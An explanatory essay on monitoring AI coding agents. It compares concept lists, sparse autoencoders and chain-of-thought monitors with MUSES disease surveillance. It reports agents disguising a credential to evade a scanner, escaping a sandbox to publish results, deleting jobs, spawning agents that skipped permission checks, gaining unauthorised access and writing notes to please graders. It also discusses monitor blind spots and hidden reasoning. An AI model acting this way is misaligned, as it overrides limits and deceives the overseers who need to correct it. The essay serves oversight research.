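Together the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but they all received the same teaching, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved through practice alone. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. And because the researchers had already discarded concepts that another program couldn't learn, the results don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can't learn.

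The concepts were mostly unusual combinations of familiar ideas. In one position, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness in the opponent's pawns so that it could later give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a lasting positional advantage. Players already have words for every part of that plan. In another concept, which one grandmaster apparently failed to learn, AlphaZero gave more weight to space and active pieces, and less to recovering lost material, than a person would. A list that named "space" and "material" would have missed how AlphaZero weighed them. The same limit applies to systems such as GAVEL, whose rules can combine named concepts only in ways that somebody thought to write down.

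### Is there a correct list inside the model?

If researchers could identify all of a model's concepts, a monitor's owner could compare them with the list to look for gaps. The most popular tool for finding concepts is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to name it.

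Two studies from 2025 suggest that such a dictionary is not unique. Patrick Leask and colleagues found that larger autoencoders find features that smaller ones miss, and that features that seem basic can be split further. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features such as "scientist" and "Germany". Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data from different random starting points, and in one large example only about 30% of the features matched. The model may still have a definite set of concepts that autoencoders fail to recover. Either way, the company can't use one of these dictionaries as a complete inventory, and it would still have to decide how finely to divide concepts, as it did with its own list.

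John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people should coin new words for machine concepts. Their method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. In their demonstrations, new words controlled the length and variety of a model's answers. People already had concepts for both, so the results show that the method can attach a word to a behaviour, but not that it can explain an unfamiliar one. To use such a word in a monitor, reviewers would still need a rule or examples they could apply.

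### Would an advanced system share our concepts anyway?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that many different learners will arrive at roughly the same concepts, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. The world contains too much detail for any mind to track, but a few summaries carry most of the information that matters at a distance. For example, it is easier to predict what a tree will do next year by thinking about the tree than about its individual cells. If the hypothesis is right, an advanced system will have concepts close to "file", "password" and "user", because these are useful for predicting what happens on a computer.

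AlphaZero provides some support for the hypothesis. Schut and colleagues note that earlier research found human-like chess concepts in its network, although it had never learned from people. But their own results suggest that a system can share human concepts and still use others that people don't. The hypothesis is easier to believe for passwords than for permission. Whether "do whatever it takes" allows an agent to use a colleague's key depends on what a particular company has decided, so a system could understand permission in general and still apply it differently from that company.

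A monitor's owner can avoid some of the difficulty by listing actions and outcomes instead of thoughts. If an agent wipes a database, the reviewer doesn't need to know which concept led to it. This works for some entries, but a long sequence of acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built to work alone for long periods tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using a credential, the model disguised the credential so the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to judge where a whole sequence is heading as well as each step.

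Even when a list names an outcome, reports of it may also fail to reach anyone. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes two incidents in which the model mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, clearly violating what the users wanted. The monitor flagged both incidents, but a second stage filtered them out, probably because it focused on the pathways to the most serious harm.

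Some prohibitions avoid the naming problem by listing what is allowed and forbidding everything else. "The agent may send data only to these three addresses" forbids sending data to any other address by any method, including addresses that don't exist yet, so nobody has to imagine the violation in advance. OpenAI's long-running model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It instead followed conflicting instructions for the benchmark it was working on, found a way out of its restricted environment, and published the results on a public website. The rule prohibited this without mentioning that website, but the software that was supposed to enforce it failed.

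A closed rule also needs careful wording. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, because an outside environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The developers had told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that this may have led the model to doubt whether the systems it found were real. The company now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the situation changes, so the model has no false statement to explain away.

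The invented company should use closed rules for network addresses, credentials and the systems an agent may access. It can't write such rules for everything, because the agents need broad permission to edit code, and that permission covers harmful edits as well as good ones.

### Searching for clusters that nobody has named

Public health departments have worked on the problem of unlisted threats for years. Many American departments receive a short note, such as "cough and nasal congestion", on each patient who arrives at an emergency room. Software sorts these notes into syndromes, which are predefined groups of symptoms, and raises an alarm when a syndrome becomes unusually common in some area. A new illness may fit no syndrome, or its cases may be split among several or go unnoticed among the many other cases in a common one.

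Nobles, Lall and colleagues (2022), in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats*, built a system called MUSES that learns its categories from the notes. It first finds 25 topics in past notes, where a topic is a set of words that tend to occur together, such as "vomiting" and "diarrhea". It then finds 25 more in the last few hours of notes, chosen to differ as much as possible from the old ones. For each new topic, it searches for an excess of cases by hospital, time of arrival, age and sex. If a group has *C* cases where past data predict *B*, and *C* is larger than *B*, its score is

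*F* = *C* ln(*C*/*B*) + *B* − *C*.

A group with nine cases where one was expected scores 11.8. If the same eight extra cases fell into a broad syndrome with 100 expected cases, the score would be only 0.3. A badly divided list dilutes the signal in this way, but here the software redraws the categories every hour. Because it examines so many groups, it compares its highest score with scores from random data.

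New York City's health department judged the 500 highest-scoring clusters from MUSES and 500 from an older method that looks for unusual single words. The data covered more than 28 million emergency visits, and the judges did not know which method had found each cluster.

| | MUSES | Single-word method |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful clusters among the top 500 | 320 (64%) | 246 (49%) |
| Clusters to read to find 100 meaningful ones | 159 | 225 |
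| Highly relevant clusters among the top 200 | 26 | 17 |

MUSES clearly did better, though only 13% of its top 200 clusters were highly relevant. The study did not run the department's ordinary syndromes on the same data, so it doesn't show how many of these events a list-based system would have missed.

In a second blinded test, covering nine months of visits, staff marked clusters to "monitor" or "ignore", and one version of MUSES learned from these marks every two weeks. It found 49 highly relevant clusters, compared with 32 for a version without feedback. It showed staff three clusters resembling ones they had chosen to ignore, compared with 78 for the other version. But the version without feedback found three kinds of event that the other missed, including patients who needed dialysis. Visits for dialysis are routine in most months, but after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 they were a sign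 that storm damage had closed the dialysis clinics.

Nobles and colleagues also ran MUSES on New York's notes from the first wave of COVID-19. At least 30 of the 33 highest-scoring clusters from March to June 2020 were related to the disease, and most of them did not mention it by name. But all 33 date from 17 March or later, and the city had confirmed its first case on 1 March. The test shows that MUSES can detect a new disease with ordinary symptoms once many people have it, but not that it would have given an earlier warning.

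The invented company could have a language model write a one-line description of each session and search those descriptions weekly for new topics, by project, tool and model version. A new tool would cause false alarms by introducing new words, as a change in hospital software does. The bigger limitation is that a cluster needs several similar cases, so a single unprecedented session would not form one, however serious it was. An agent that knew about the search might also vary its conduct to avoid notice, which patients don't do when they describe their complaints. Nobles and colleagues say the absence of a cluster should not count as evidence that nothing has happened, and recommend running their system alongside existing syndromes rather than replacing them.

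### Reading whole sessions with a broad question

A language model can look for single cases. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it was using one, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor its internal coding agents. The monitor read everything an agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning, and looked for signs of misalignment in general. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Across tens of millions of sessions, it raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none of the highest severity.

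These counts imply fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, which is reassuring if the monitor works, but a harmful session that it missed is counted as harmless. If it caught every case of the worst conduct, finding none in 10 million independent sessions would show with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 3 in 10 million. If it caught one case in ten, the limit would be about 3 in a million. Finding no cases would set no limit on the rate of a kind of conduct that the monitor couldn't detect at all.

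OpenAI checked the monitor against problems that employees had reported independently, and the monitor had flagged all of them. However, employees report only what they notice, so both they and the monitor could miss conduct that looks normal to people. A strong model watching agents built on similar models may also share their blind spots or even cooperate with them. OpenAI also runs older models as monitors, which makes a shared failure less likely.

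The counts describe the agents OpenAI used at that time. The long-running model came later, and during limited internal use it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and built a monitor that could stop a session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The replay is good evidence about failures OpenAI had already seen but, as OpenAI says, no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

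A broad monitor depends heavily on the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that today's language models can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token, so in a long calculation they have to write down intermediate results and read them back. A monitor that reads these notes can discover a plan even if the planned action is not on any list. For example, the model that disguised its credential had written that it was doing so to get round the scanner.

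This advantage may not last. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good can teach a model to leave things out, and new designs may let models reason without writing anything. Developers can also damage it by accident. Anthropic tries hard to avoid training on its model's reasoning, but found that configuration errors had caused some training runs to do so. Korbak and colleagues warn that if a model can do a task without written reasoning, innocent-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety.

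### Where the other companies' monitors did not look

Anthropic's monitors also read sessions and flag concerning conduct, and its researchers examine about 50 sessions a week by hand. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, reports that the monitors read 100% of one major category of coding-agent output, 25% of another, and 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. If an agent misbehaves in 100 separate exchanges and the monitor reads a random 0.2% of traffic, it has an 18% chance of reading at least one of them.

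In one case, an employee whose AI use was neither monitored nor logged gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of these deleted many jobs, and the company learned of it from the damage. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

The July incidents had a similar cause. Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, mostly after the fact. According to a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, the earliest incident took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A better vocabulary would not have helped, because "gains unauthorised access to a computer" would be an obvious entry on any list. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most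 other internal use of its frontier agents.

Google DeepMind has also tested such a monitor on a million coding-agent tasks. Shah and Flynn (2026) report in *Securing the future of AI agents* that most flagged events came from misunderstanding or overeagerness rather than hostile intent. No one can tell from these accounts how much went unnoticed. After reviewing Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but suspected that other, similar behaviours had gone undetected.

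### Turning an unexplained case into a listed concept

In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The company took this as a sign that the model was learning to please whoever graded its work, and it discarded three days of training. Few people would have put this behaviour on a list beforehand, which makes it a good test of how a list should grow. If the invented company's agents started doing the same thing, the case might go through these steps:

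| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The weekly search groups nine sessions with notes to "the reviewer" | Software proposes the group |
| Mark | The cluster gets the mark "monitor", and each session is coded "no entry fits" | The reviewer on duty |
| Describe | A search of old logs finds 31 more cases, and a draft rule reads "Addresses a reviewer whom nobody mentioned" | The safety team |
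| Test | Two people who did not write the rule code 60 sessions with it | A third person settles differences |
| List | The concept becomes C-0043 in the next release | The policy's owner |
| Set the alarm | Matching sessions go to a reviewer, and none are stopped | The policy's owner, with the agents' users |

The policy's owner should ask whether the concept would change what the monitor does. A note to an imaginary reviewer may be an attempt to influence whoever checks the work, which is a reason to have a person read the session even though the note harms nobody. If the draft had described only a writing habit, the owner could have rejected it and kept the cases on file.

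One person makes the most consequential decision much earlier, by marking a cluster "ignore" or dismissing an alert. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some real warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company can have a second person reread a random tenth of all dismissals and let every "ignore" mark expire after three months. A project's manager shouldn't have the final say on alerts about that project, because each alert delays the manager's own work.

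In urgent cases, the reviewer on duty should be able to pause an agent or add a temporary alarm without waiting for a release, and the policy's owner can confirm or cancel that action within a few days. Anthropic's April report describes a looser arrangement, in which staff report strange behaviour in an internal channel and weigh several factors before deciding how much effort to spend on it. They are less likely to investigate a rare failure with no clear path to a major incident. That is a sensible use of limited time, but new kinds of failure are usually rare at first and often have no clear path to harm. Anthropic had not evaluated how well these investigations catch misaligned models.

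If reviewers spend ten minutes on each of the ten highest-scoring clusters every week, they will spend about 87 hours a year reading clusters, compared with 2,400 hours rechecking the listed concepts.

The company may eventually find a cluster of sessions that resemble one another in a way reviewers can't explain. It can still number the cluster, store the sessions as examples and train a detector on them, since the grandmasters also learned from examples without a definition. Until someone works out what the sessions have in common, the policy's owner can't tell whether they are dangerous. The detector should therefore send new cases to a reviewer and pause the agent only before irreversible actions.
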